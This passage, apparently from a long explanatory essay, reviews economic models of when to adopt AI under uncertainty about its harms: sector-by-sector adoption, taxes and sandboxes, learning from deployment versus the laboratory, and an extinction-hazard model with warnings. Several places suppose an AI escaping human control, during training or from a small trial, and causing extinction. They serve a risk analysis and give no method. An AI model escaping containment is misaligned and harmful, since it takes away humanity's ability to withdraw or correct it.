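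The damages are the weakest input. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on methods for analysing AI risk, points out that the recommended policies depend on damage thresholds and asks how anyone would estimate the damages. Acemoglu and Lensman offer no evidence for the range of one to five, and they list careful measurement as future work.

Furman's *Regulating AI* reports estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth. The example's two cases add 0.6 and 1.8 points. Those who expect superintelligence expect much larger gains, which the model cannot represent. It requires the growth rate g_N to stay below the discount rate r, because otherwise the discounted value of the future is infinite. At a discount rate of 4 percent, it therefore cannot be used for an AI that makes the economy grow by 10 percent a year.

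### Firms, taxes and sandboxes

Left to themselves, firms adopt too early, because they bear only part of the damage they might do. A firm follows the planner's rule, but with its private damage, γ, in place of δ. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms whose private damage is the square root of the social damage, so firms in a sector that would do damage of four bear only two. At the slower growth rate, firms would have switched 92 percent of sectors by year 30, compared with 29 percent under the planner. At the faster rate, firms would have switched 37 percent, compared with 14 percent under the planner.

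Firms may also adopt AI in the wrong order. If the sectors where AI does the most harm bear the least damage themselves, they adopt it first. For example, spreading disinformation through social media may be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for the platforms.

A tax on using the technology can correct both problems if each sector has its own rate:

tax = pℓη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(r − g_N).

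The tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores. In year 30, a sector with social damage of four and private damage of two would pay about 19 percent of its output at the slower growth rate and 132 percent at the faster rate, which amounts to a ban. The tax falls as optimism grows and rises as capability grows, so it eventually reaches zero only if society learns faster than the technology improves (ℓ > g_N).

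Regulators may not know enough to set a tax rate for every sector. A single rate delays adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so it achieves the best outcome only if the sectors that do the most social damage also bear the most private damage. Acemoglu and Lensman propose a *regulatory sandbox*, in which sectors below some level of potential damage may adopt freely and the rest must wait until a set date. They prove that when firms bear less than the full damage, some sandbox always improves on leaving them alone. If the order in which sectors would adopt on their own is exactly the reverse of the best one, a sandbox does at least as well as any uniform tax.

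Regulators still need to know roughly which uses are dangerous, as they do under the European Union's AI Act, which singles out "high-risk" uses. The sandbox in this model also generates no evidence, since the evidence arrives with or without it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) instead use "sandbox" to mean a trial that developers run to produce information before the regulator decides on release.

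Restricting AI according to each sector's risk works for harms that stay in the sector where they start, but does much less against extinction. If an AI could escape human control, it might do so from a bank as easily as from a weapons laboratory, so a ban in the most dangerous sectors would not protect people from its use in the others.

### What a human life is worth in the model

The planner in this model is risk-neutral, so an extra unit of output is worth the same to a rich society as to a poor one. The planner can still have good reason to wait, as in the wild-land model, but risk neutrality matters more when people may die than when they may lose income.

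Jones (2023) explains in *The A.I. Dilemma* that if the value of consumption rose in proportion to its amount, a year of life would be worth exactly one year's consumption. Estimates of what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying put it at about six years' consumption. People value life so highly because extra consumption matters less the more they already have, and no amount of it helps someone who is dead.

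Jones then considers an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the benefits of extra consumption diminish faster, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4 percent. For a risk-neutral society, a 10 percent gain in consumption always outweighs a 1 percent chance of losing it, so it would never stop and would be certain to go extinct eventually.

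Risk neutrality therefore makes a planner much too willing to risk extinction for growth. But Jones found that even a risk-averse planner may accept a large chance of extinction if AI also extends lives, because the gain, like the loss, is then in years of life. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that attitudes to risk strongly affect the trade-off and leave them for later work.

### Can time alone reveal an extinction risk?

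Acemoglu and Lensman assume for simplicity that learning does not depend on adoption. Their one-sentence defense is that society can gradually recognize many misuses of a new technology without adopting it widely. This is plausible for the harms they mainly discuss. Researchers can show that a chatbot writes convincing propaganda before it has millions of users, and one country can watch what happens in another. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2026) calls this learning by waiting, as opposed to learning by doing, and derives a limit on deployment speed that adapts to both. Gans objects that harms often surface only in real use.

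Taken literally, the assumption fails for extinction. In the model, a disaster can arrive in year 12 even if no sector has adopted the technology, in which case it does no damage and only reveals to the planner that the technology is dangerous. But an AI that nobody has deployed would not cause extinction unless it escaped during training or testing. A century without extinction would therefore be about equally likely whether the unused AI was safe or deadly, so by Bayes' rule the planner's belief about the danger would barely change. If a deployed AI caused extinction, nobody would be left to learn from it.

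If waiting taught the planner nothing, the belief used in the threshold formula would stay at 20 percent. Adoption would then never rise above 70 percent of sectors at the slower growth rate, or above 10 percent at the faster one. In the original example, adoption eventually reaches 100 percent at both rates because the planner comes to believe that the danger would have shown itself by then.

The model also uses one number, ℓ, for both how soon the danger strikes and how fast society learns. If ℓ were zero, the formula would have the planner adopt everywhere as soon as the new technology was better, because the disaster would never happen. With extinction, however, an ℓ of zero would mean only that society learns nothing from research, and the AI could still be deadly once in use. A model of extinction therefore needs a hazard λ that is separate from the learning rate ℓ.

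The model still works if we reinterpret "disaster" as the discovery that the AI is dangerous. Suppose researchers studying a dangerous AI in the laboratory have a 5 percent chance each year of finding proof that it is dangerous. In the years when they find nothing, belief that the AI is dangerous falls exactly as before. The lock-in probability η becomes the chance that society has already adopted the AI and cannot withdraw it in time. The learning now comes from the search, so belief stops falling if the researchers stop looking.

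Under this reading, the result about growth no longer holds. If an AI is of the dangerous kind, extinction destroys the life people could have had without it, and a more capable AI does not make that life any better. Suppose the planner makes one decision for the whole economy, values a year of life at six times consumption as Jones does, and keeps the other numbers from the example. The planner should then adopt after about 39 years if the technology grows at 2.6 percent, but after only 24 if it grows at 3.8 percent. Greater capability could still be a reason for more caution if it made AI more likely to kill everyone, but the reason would then be the higher hazard, since extinction is already the worst outcome.

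These dates are also too early because the model omits the possibility that a deployed AI kills everyone before researchers discover the flaw. Including that possibility would lengthen the delay. Years of safe use would then also be evidence about the risk, which the model cannot represent.

Time can reveal a danger without any research if someone has already taken the dangerous step. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (2026), Liski and Salanié study catastrophes that begin when some quantity, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, passes an unknown threshold, but become visible only after an uncertain delay. For example, the melting of the Greenland ice sheet may already be unstoppable without anyone knowing it. They use "legacy" to mean the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe. If society stops taking new steps, the legacy shrinks as time passes without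 a catastrophe, but this provides no evidence about levels of the quantity that society has never reached.

If pulling back would make the catastrophe less severe, a planner facing a high legacy should retreat sharply, wait, and later return to the old level or exceed it. Otherwise, the planner should become bolder and enjoy the benefits while they last. Extinction seems to belong to the second case if society can no longer prevent it by withdrawing the AI. This conclusion is uncomfortable, and it makes the ability to withdraw AI after a warning more valuable.

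Gan draws a related distinction for AI, following Bostrom. *State hazard* comes from continuing to use a model at its present level of ability, so the total grows with every month of use. *Step hazard* is the danger of moving to a more capable model, and it depends on how far developers advance rather than on how long they take. Pausing the development of stronger models stops the step hazard for the length of the pause, but people keep using the existing models and remain exposed to the state hazard. If nothing goes wrong, people have reason to think the existing models are safer than they had feared, but they learn much less about the next one.

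## Theory: a danger that only adoption reveals

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the danger as time passes. In Gans's model, published in *Economic Policy* in 2025, the planner learns only by letting people use the technology, which reverses much of the advice.

Many harms are hard to assess before a technology is in real use. Economic Policy's plain-language summary, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers among them. Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but not whether students who rely on it for years stop learning to write. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recalls two of Thomas Midgley's inventions, leaded gasoline, which poisoned people, and Freon, which damaged the ozone layer. Governments eventually banned both.

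Environmental economists met the same problem in 1984, when Freeman, and separately Miller and Lad, pointed out that the Arrow–Fisher result changes if only development produces the information. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled* (1985) accepts that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells. But Fisher and Hanemann made two points that also matter for AI. They thought such cases unusual, since people mostly learn about environmental damage from research, and they noted that the right amount of development depends on how much it takes to learn anything.

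### The two-period model

In each of two periods, the planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. The share in the first period is x. AI brings a benefit b per unit of use. If it is harmful, it also does damage D per unit, where D is larger than b, so a planner who knew AI was harmful would not use it. The planner believes that AI is harmful with probability p.

If the AI is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability x. Full adoption always exposes the harm, adoption in a tenth of the economy exposes it one time in ten, and no adoption never exposes it. In other words, the rate of learning from deployment, m, equals the share of adoption. The damage occurs whether or not the planner notices it, and there are no false alarms. After a quiet first period, belief falls to

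p(1 − x) / [p(1 − x) + 1 − p].

With a starting belief of 30 percent and adoption in half the economy, a quiet period lowers belief to about 18 percent.

The examples below use b = 1, D = 3 and a discount factor β of 0.9. A planner who will never learn anything should adopt AI everywhere if b is greater than pD, and nowhere otherwise. With these values, the planner should adopt if the belief p is below one in three. Gans calls planners below this cut-off optimistic and those above it pessimistic.

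### If society can withdraw AI

Suppose that the planner can withdraw AI completely after the first period. Adopting it everywhere then has an expected value of

b − pD + β(1 − p)b.

The planner takes the average first-period result, good or bad, and keeps AI in the second period only if it has turned out to be harmless. This is better than staying out when

p < (1 + β)b / (D + βb) = 1.9 / 3.9 ≈ 0.49.

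(The 2024 draft by Gans prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus.)

A planner with a belief of 40 percent should therefore adopt AI everywhere, despite expecting to lose 0.2 in the first period. The 60 percent chance that the AI is harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period is worth 0.54 after discounting, so the whole plan is worth 0.34.

A small trial would bring this planner a loss and no benefit. If less than a quarter of the economy used AI, the planner would still put the probability that AI is dangerous above one in three after a quiet first period, and would stop anyway. Above a quarter, each extra unit of adoption loses 0.2 now but raises the value of the later decision by 0.72. The planner should therefore adopt AI everywhere or nowhere.

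Learning strengthens the case for adoption at every belief, but in this example it changes the decision only for beliefs between 0.33 and 0.49. Planners with lower beliefs would adopt AI everywhere even if they learned nothing. The range shrinks if use is less informative than Gans assumes. For example, if full adoption exposed a harmful AI only half the time, the upper cut-off would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40.

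### If adoption is permanent

Now suppose that any sector that adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second. If the planner plans to extend AI to the rest of the economy after a quiet period, the expected value is

(x + β)(b − pD) + βp(D − b) × x(1 − x).

The first part is what the same adoption would be worth without learning, and the second is the value of learning. When a share x of the economy has adopted AI, the planner notices the harm with probability x but can protect only the remaining share, 1 − x, from it. Learning therefore has no value when adoption is zero, because the planner notices nothing, or when it is complete, because nothing is left to protect. The product x(1 − x) and the value of learning are both largest when half the economy has adopted AI.

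Learning therefore pulls both kinds of planner towards the middle. Where partial adoption is best, the best share is

x = 1/2 + (b − pD) / [2βp(D − b)],

which is above one half for an optimist and below one half for a pessimist.

| Belief that AI is harmful | Adoption without learning | Permanent adoption, with learning | Reversible adoption, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
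| 25% | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 35% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An optimistic planner who sees a 30 percent chance that AI is dangerous would adopt it everywhere if they expected to learn nothing more about the danger, for an expected value of 0.19. Holding back 41 percent of the economy loses about 0.04 in the first period but adds 0.13, because the planner can keep AI out of those sectors if it proves harmful. This raises the expected value to 0.28. Full adoption is best only if the planner's probability of danger is below b / [D + β(D − b)], or about 21 percent.

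In this example, a pessimistic planner with a belief of 35 percent would not adopt AI without the prospect of learning more about the danger. With that prospect, the planner should use AI in 46 percent of the economy. Doing so loses about 0.02 on average in the first period, but the chance to expand after a quiet period is worth about 0.11.

Such trials are worthwhile only when belief is below about 0.375. Just below that level, the best trial covers 41 percent of the economy. Above it, the planner should not adopt AI at all. The draft's cut-off would be about 0.42 here. At that belief, a trial that revealed no danger would still persuade the planner to expand, but running the trial would be worse than not adopting AI. The formula above also corrects an error in the draft's formula for the best share.

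Gans suggests that with more than two periods, a pessimist could start with some adoption and expand it as periods without visible harm built up confidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who also treat adoption as permanent, add that a side effect may become visible only after enough time has passed. If so, a government that expands adoption quickly after a short period without visible harm may be relying on very weak evidence of safety.

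### If a laboratory can find the harm

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which, if AI is harmful, researchers discover the harm with probability ℓ in the first period, whether or not anyone uses the AI. If adoption is reversible, the first-period choice affects neither what the planner learns nor what the planner can do later. So the planner should adopt AI at once if b is greater than pD and wait otherwise, as without learning.

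If adoption is permanent, the planner should adopt AI at once only if

p < b / [D + βℓ(D − b)].

With a laboratory that detects half of harmful AIs, the cut-off falls from 0.33 to about 0.26, so some optimists should now wait. Pessimists would have waited anyway. Gans summarizes the effect of learning on first-period adoption in four cases:

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Permanent adoption |
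|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Faster | Slower for optimists; faster for moderate pessimists; unchanged for strong pessimists |
| Laboratory | Unchanged | Slower for optimists; unchanged for pessimists |

"Faster" here means that learning adds to the return from early adoption, even if the planner would have adopted AI everywhere anyway.

When adoption is permanent, a good laboratory is worth much more than a trial on the public. At a belief of 30 percent, a planner with a perfect laboratory waits and gets an expected value of 0.63, compared with 0.28 for a planner who can learn only from use. These values exclude the cost of research, but the gap is large enough to justify spending a lot on it. Gans also recommends making laboratory evidence more precise, since it may be the cheapest way to learn.

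Laboratory evidence works best when a product behaves the same way in the laboratory and in the world, and governments already rely on it for drugs and building materials. It works less well when the harm depends on how people adapt. A new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change people's behavior once millions use it. Economic Policy concludes that, unless people are very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms while it lasts. For harms of this kind, the organizers of a pause would have to explain how anyone could learn about them without deployment.

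### Reducing the damage instead of learning about it

Governments can also spend money to reduce D. Gans suggests retraining and social security for displaced workers, stronger cybersecurity, and a library of time-stamped historical records to protect against AI-made forgeries. Such spending can replace learning from deployment, because learning helps the planner avoid damage and is less valuable when there is less damage to avoid.

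In the reversible example with a belief of 40 percent, if D is 3, the planner adopts AI only to learn from its use. If mitigation lowers D to 2, the planner expects a gain of 0.2 from the first period alone and would adopt AI even if its use revealed nothing. The value of learning also halves, since it is proportional to D − b.

In this case, mitigation raises adoption overall as long as the planner discounts the future at all. It reduces the adoption that learning adds, but lower damage also makes AI more attractive directly, and this effect is larger. Gans's statement that mitigation lowers adoption is true only of the part that learning adds. When the evidence comes from a laboratory and adoption is permanent, mitigation and learning work together instead, because lower damage gives the planner less reason to hold back while waiting for the evidence.

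Reversibility also depends partly on policy. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans proposes more small experiments while the damage is still easy to limit, and reforms that make adoption easier to reverse, rather than a choice between adopting AI and refusing it. The draft adds that governments could fund several different approaches to building AI, so that society has an alternative if the dominant one turns out to be harmful. These measures could matter more than the timing of adoption. In the example, they can move a planner with a belief of 40 percent from no adoption to full adoption.

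### Testing on a few people first

Gans assumes that the chance of discovering harm rises linearly with adoption, but the first few users often reveal most of what there is to find. A harm that affects one user in a thousand will probably show up among the first ten thousand, and the next ten million will reveal little more.

Guerreiro and colleagues build their model around this possibility. A developer can first give an AI system to a limited number of users, which software companies call *beta testing*. A test with κ users is certain to produce useful information, and a smaller test with μ users produces it with probability (μ/κ)^α. Because α is below 1, each additional user raises this probability by less than the one before. If α is one half, a test with a quarter of the κ users has a 50% chance of producing the information.

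In their model, the regulator should allow immediate release if the expected benefits cover the expected harm, and otherwise require a test. The best size for the test is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. N is the population, and Λ is the discounted gain per person from a better later decision, divided by the net loss per test user. Suppose that 1 percent of the population would be certain to produce the information, that α is one half, and that Λ is one hundredth. The best test then covers 0.25 percent of the population and has an even chance of success. Even a gain that is tiny for each person can justify a test, because the whole population shares it while only the test users bring about the loss.

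A learning curve of this shape also changes the advice in Gans's model. Suppose that using AI in 1 percent of the economy would certainly expose the harm. In the reversible example, the planner with a belief of 40 percent should then start with 1 percent, for an expected value of about 0.54, instead of adopting AI everywhere, for 0.34. With permanent adoption and a less extreme curve, where the chance of discovery is the square root of x, the optimist with a belief of 30 percent should adopt AI in 41 percent of the economy instead of 59 percent, and pessimists should keep experimenting up to a belief of about 41 percent. So the claim that harms surface only in real use does not by itself justify rapid adoption, and may justify only a small trial.

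Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator should approve or forbid each system at the start. That seems too strict. If some users can never give up an AI, a regulator may still learn from their use whether to let everyone else have it, as Gans's analysis of partial adoption shows. Guerreiro and colleagues are more cautious about what a test proves, since the short-run effects in their model can differ from the long-run ones. A regulator may rightly withdraw a system after finding little harm if too much uncertainty remains.

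They favor limits on the number of users over taxes because they expect developers to be more optimistic than society. A developer who thinks harm is unlikely will not worry much about paying for it later. A regulator could charge a tax in advance and adjust it to the developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they are, since pessimists pay less. If the regulator instead limits the number of users and decides again after the test, it does not have to know what developers believe. This advantage matters even more if the damage could exceed what a company can pay.

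Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to a group of companies instead of the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partner organizations and mentions more than 40 others. Guerreiro and colleagues present this as a restricted release meant to produce information about risks, but Anthropic mainly wanted the partners to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could use similar models. It also promised to report within 90 days on what it had learned, and planned to refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model. The project was therefore at least as much an attempt at safety progress as a beta test. It does show that a company can take a step between keeping a model in the laboratory and releasing it to everyone.

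### Pilots as a third choice

Companies adopting AI face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can deploy AI throughout its business, wait for better AI, or run a limited pilot. Full deployment has a cost the firm can't recover and ties the firm to a system that may benefit only partly from later progress. A pilot brings in no revenue, but the firm learns how to use AI and can still decline to deploy it.

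The pilot is better than waiting when it costs less than it adds to the expected value of the later decision. In one of Tewari's illustrative cases, full deployment is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and the pilot 0.117, so the firm should run the pilot but not yet deploy AI fully. If the installed system could capture 80 percent of future progress instead of 20 percent, immediate deployment would be the best choice, worth 0.358. Tewari, who works at a firm that invests in AI, also finds that faster expected progress can be a reason to delay full deployment, because a company adopting AI now would be committing itself to a system that will soon be out of date.

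The firm in this model risks wasting money on old technology rather than harming anyone, and its pilot is certain to build skill instead of testing for a danger. But the same comparison applies to a planner. In Gans's example, a planner who sees a 40 percent chance that AI is harmful, and who cannot reverse adoption, should stay out if the only alternative is to adopt AI in a large part of the economy. A pilot that could detect half of harmful AIs while exposing almost nobody would be worth up to 0.18. If it could detect only a quarter, it would be worth nothing, because even a clean result would not persuade the planner to adopt AI.

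### Harm that arrives in survivable amounts

All these models depend on people surviving the harm and noticing it in time. In Gans's example, a harmful AI does its damage in the first period, and the planner survives to read the evidence and decide what to do in the second. The damage is also proportional to use, so halving adoption halves the loss. Proportional damage is a reasonable assumption for misinformation or lost jobs, but if an AI could kill everyone, restricting it to half the economy would not save half the population.

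In the reversible example, the planner accepts a 40 percent chance of a net loss of 2 in the first period because the planner will then know the truth and can withdraw the AI. If that loss were extinction, nobody would be left to withdraw the AI, so the case for even a small trial would depend on a warning coming first.

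## Theory: when deployment can both warn and kill

People who deploy a dangerous AI may get a warning in time to withdraw it, or they may all die first. Researchers may also find the danger before anyone deploys the AI. Even Koh and Sanguanmoo, whose model combines learning by waiting with learning from use, assume that society survives to act on bad news. Their model is also too general to give a simple threshold for how likely danger must be before a planner should wait.

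### Bad news that the user survives

Economists use the word *experimentation* for trying something partly to find out how good it is. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyzes experiments in which the news is bad. It gives the example of lithium-ion batteries, which are lighter than the nickel–cadmium batteries aircraft makers had used. After people suspected lithium-ion batteries of causing fires on Boeing's 787, Airbus went back to nickel–cadmium for its A350.

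In the simplest version, a good machine never breaks down and a bad one breaks down at random. A single breakdown proves the machine is bad, while each day without one makes it slightly more likely that the machine is good. Bonatti and Horner observe that this kind of learning arises naturally when people start using a new technology. Horner and Skrzypacz note in a survey that the opposite happens in models where people wait for a "breakthrough" that proves something works.

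The best plan is to use the new machine until it breaks down and then switch to the safe one for good, as long as the initial belief that it is bad is below

(r + k)c / [(rh + c)k],

where c is the yearly cost of the safe machine, k is the breakdown rate of a bad one and h is the cost of a breakdown. Suppose that the safe machine costs 1 a year, that a bad machine breaks down once in ten years on average, and that each breakdown costs 20. A bad machine then costs 2 a year on average. Someone who could never switch back should choose the new machine only if the chance that it is bad is below 50 percent. With a discount rate of 2 percent, someone who can switch back after the first breakdown should try it at any belief up to 86 percent.

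The limit rises to 98 percent if ten users share their results, because the other nine can learn from one user's breakdown. Ten countries trying out a potentially lethal AI would not have this advantage, since one failure could kill everyone in all ten.

In Keller and Rady's model, users learn about an option only by using it. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) lets people study one option while using another, as a government can study a policy it has not adopted. If one option is known to be safe, they should study the risky one as much as possible and start using it once they are confident enough that it is good. If bad news usually comes faster than good news, they then keep using it unless bad news arrives. Lizzeri and colleagues found that the ability to study an option without using it is most valuable when beliefs, discount rates and the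 speed of news are all intermediate. A bad option in their model yields nothing, but it does not kill the user.

### Adding extinction

The following model is an original adaptation of Keller and Rady's, with two changes. First, the disaster ends everything, so useful information must come from separate warnings. Second, those warnings can arrive with or without deployment.

People's welfare is s a year without AI and s + g with it. As before, the planner believes AI is dangerous with probability p, and a dangerous AI causes extinction at rate λ while people use it. It also produces warnings, at rate ℓ while society waits and at rate m after deployment. A safe AI never produces a warning. After a warning, the planner gives up AI for good.

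If the AI is dangerous, each year of use brings the gain g but carries a chance λ of destroying a future worth s/r. The planner therefore loses sλ/r − g a year on average. The losses stop when either extinction or a warning arrives, and discounting reduces the weight of later ones. Compared with never deploying AI, the total expected loss from deploying a dangerous one is

K = (sλ/r − g) / (r + λ + m).

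This is positive only if sλ exceeds gr. Otherwise the planner would use AI even after learning that it was dangerous.

Waiting a little longer loses g a year if the AI is safe. If it is dangerous, waiting postpones the loss K, which is worth rK a year, and may bring a warning that avoids it altogether, which is worth ℓK a year. The planner should deploy at once only if (1 − p)g is at least p(r + ℓ)K, or

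p/(1 − p) ≤ g(r + λ + m) / [(r + ℓ)(sλ/r − g)].

A planner only needs to compare deploying now with waiting slightly longer, because the planner's belief that AI is dangerous can only fall while no warning arrives. A planner who is ready to deploy now would be even more willing to deploy later. For the same reason, a planner who has deployed AI keeps it until a warning arrives.

If p is too high, the planner should wait until it falls to the limit. As in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the odds of danger are multiplied by e^(−ℓt) after t quiet years. If ℓ is zero, the odds never fall, so the planner never deploys.

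### How worried is too worried?

For illustration, suppose s is 1, so the unit of value is one year of life without AI. Suppose also that AI adds 10 percent to welfare, the discount rate is 2 percent, and a dangerous AI has an extinction hazard of 5 percent a year. The future without AI is then worth 50.

| Warnings while waiting (ℓ) | Warnings in use (m) | Highest belief at which to deploy now | Best wait at a belief of 10% |
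|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.7% | None |
| 10% a year | 0 | 2.4% | 15.2 years |
| 10% a year | 10% a year | 5.6% | 6.3 years |
| 10% a year | 35% a year | 12.7% | None |
| 0 | 10% a year | 26.2% | None |

A planner who sees a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous should deploy it immediately if there is nothing to learn. If warnings arrive at a rate of 10 percent a year both before and after deployment, the same planner should wait about six years.

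Equal rates of learning do not cancel out. Warnings before deployment let the planner avoid all of the danger, whereas a warning after deployment may come too late. With m at 10 percent and λ at 5 percent, extinction comes before the first warning one time in three. Learning favors immediate deployment on balance only if

m > ℓ(1 + λ/r).

In the example, m must be at least three and a half times ℓ. Raising ℓ from zero to 10 percent makes each year of waiting six times as valuable in the dangerous case, because r + ℓ rises from 2 to 12 percent. To offset this, warnings from deployment must cut the loss K to a sixth of its size. That requires r + λ + m to rise from 7 to 42 percent, so m must be at least 35 percent.

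Waiting gains little in the middle case. Never deploying is worth 50, deploying at once is worth 53.1, and waiting up to 6.3 years is worth 53.3. The wait cuts the chance of extinction from 3.3 to 1.8 percent, but the lost years of AI offset most of that benefit. If the planner waited 6.3 years for research that could not find anything, the loss would be 0.37, more than the 0.22 the planner hoped to gain. A planner should therefore be fairly sure that the research works before waiting for it.

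The case for waiting is much stronger for a planner who cares about the distant future, because a few decades of AI matter little compared with a very long future. Without any learning, lowering the discount rate to 0.1 percent reduces the limit only from 12.7 to 9.3 percent. With both rates of learning at 10 percent, however, the limit falls from 5.6 to 0.3 percent, and a planner with a belief of 10 percent should wait 36 years. Warnings in use would have to come 51 times as fast as warnings from research for immediate deployment to be the better choice.

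All these figures leave out safety progress. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest adding it by letting a dangerous technology become safe at a rate that falls as people use it more widely. If researchers have a 5 percent chance each year of making a dangerous AI safe, but only before deployment, the highest acceptable belief falls from 5.6 to 3.6 percent with both kinds of warning at 10 percent a year.

### If society cannot act on a warning

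If society cannot withdraw the AI after a warning, m drops out of the rule, and the highest acceptable belief falls from 5.6 to 2.4 percent. At a belief of 10 percent, the best wait rises from 6.3 to 15.2 years, and the gain from waiting rather than deploying immediately rises from 0.2 to 1.7 years of present welfare.

The effect is intermediate when warnings only sometimes lead to withdrawal. If each warning has a 50 percent chance of doing so, and the AI otherwise stays in use until the next warning, m counts at half its rate and the limit is 4.0 percent. Companies that promise to learn from deployment therefore need to explain how they could take the AI out of use, especially once hospitals, armies and other firms depend on it.

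It also matters which dangerous AIs produce warnings. Suppose that half of them produce warnings at a rate of 20 percent a year and the other half never do. The average rate is still 10 percent, but the highest acceptable belief falls from 5.6 percent to 3.7 percent, because faster warnings from the first half only partly make up for the lack of warnings from the second. So many small failures in deployed systems do not show that m is high for the systems that matter most.

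### Trying AI on a small scale

*An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can be best to invest gradually when the investment is irreversible and the investor learns more by investing more. Whether this applies to a potentially fatal AI depends on how the hazard changes with scale.

Suppose that laboratory research finds nothing, so only deployment can produce a warning, and that a trial in 1 percent of the economy carries 1 percent of the hazard of full deployment but produces warnings as quickly. The trial works almost exactly like a laboratory with ℓ at 10 percent. Without the option of a trial, the planner should deploy AI fully at any belief up to 26 percent. With that option, the planner should deploy fully only below 5.6 percent and otherwise start with a trial. At a belief of 10 percent, the trial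 should last about six years. Even at 30 percent, where the planner would otherwise reject AI for good, a trial of about twenty years followed by full deployment is worth 51.9, compared with 50 for rejecting AI.

If an AI could escape from a small trial as easily as from a large deployment, the trial would be worse than full deployment, because it would carry the whole hazard for a hundredth of the gain. At a belief of 10 percent, starting with the trial is better than deploying AI fully only if the trial's hazard is below about 2.2 percent a year, or 45 percent of the full hazard.

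Tewari, who recommends pilot projects for companies, cites a warning from the literature on real options that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the investor has a credible right to continue or stop and can limit the possible loss. A company's pilot usually meets this test because the company can lose only what it spends, but a small trial of a potentially lethal AI meets it only if containment works.

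### When extra wealth matters less and less

The gain g is a gain in welfare, not in money, so even an enormous economic boom may produce a modest g.

The size of the welfare gain from higher consumption depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, which Jones writes as γ. When γ is 2, and a year of life today is again worth six times consumption, welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/C, where C is consumption relative to today's. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even infinite consumption would raise welfare by only a sixth. The next table uses these figures to set g in the extinction model, with ℓ and m both at 10 percent a year.

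| How welfare depends on consumption | Gain from doubling consumption | Highest acceptable belief | Gain from infinite consumption | Highest acceptable belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100% | 49% | No limit | 100% |
| Logarithmically (γ = 1) | 11.6% | 6.4% | No limit | 100% |
| Bounded (γ = 2) | 8.3% | 4.7% | 16.7% | 9.2% |
| Bounded (γ = 3) | 6.3% | 3.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |

If welfare rose in proportion to consumption, a planner would knowingly use an AI with a 5 percent yearly extinction hazard once it made people more than three and a half times as rich. With logarithmic welfare, the AI would have to make them about three million times as rich. With γ at 2 or 3, no amount of wealth would be enough.

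Jones reached similar conclusions for a single gamble instead of a continuing hazard. If AI immediately brings infinite consumption, society should accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1 percent when γ is 2 and 2.6 percent when γ is 3. Those limits rise to 30 and 27 percent if AI also halves the death rate. Caring more about the future lowers the limits if AI brings only wealth, but raises them above 90 percent with the lower death rate.

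In the extinction model, a planner also accepts much more risk when AI lengthens lives. If the number of births stayed the same and people lived twice as long, the population would eventually double. Treating this as a doubling of total welfare from the start puts the highest acceptable risk at 49 percent, even for a planner who thinks extra wealth is almost worthless. So what a planner expects AI to do for medicine may affect the decision more than any forecast of economic growth.

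### How slowly survival teaches

After deployment, a planner learns from survival as well as from warnings, since each year that humanity survives is slight evidence that AI is safe. If a dangerous AI has an extinction hazard of 1 percent a year, humanity will survive ten years of using it about 90 percent of the time. Surviving ten years therefore reduces the odds of danger by only about 10 percent, which lowers a 10 percent probability of danger to 9.1 percent. Halving the odds would take 69 years. Over a century of use, however, the same hazard would have a 63 percent chance of killing everyone.

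Safe years tell a planner more about a high hazard than about a low one. If a dangerous AI would have a hazard of 5 percent a year, ten safe years reduce a 10 percent belief that the AI is dangerous to 6.3 percent. Such a fall is less reassuring than it seems if the planner does not know how large the hazard would be. Suppose the 10 percent belief is divided equally between an AI with a yearly hazard of 20 percent and one with a yearly hazard of 1 percent. After ten safe years, the planner puts the total chance of danger at only 5.5 percent, but 87 percent of that chance now comes from the lower hazard, about which the planner can learn very little from survival.

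Developers may still become more willing to take risks with each safe year. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) uses "weak optimism" to mean confidence that grows enough for a company to continue but not enough to make continuing worthwhile for society.

### May survivors count their survival as evidence?

Some researchers doubt that people may draw even these modest conclusions from having survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, point out that nobody can find their own extinction in the historical record. Their title refers to the catastrophes that this hides from view. ("Anthropic" here means "relating to observers" and has nothing to do with the AI company.)

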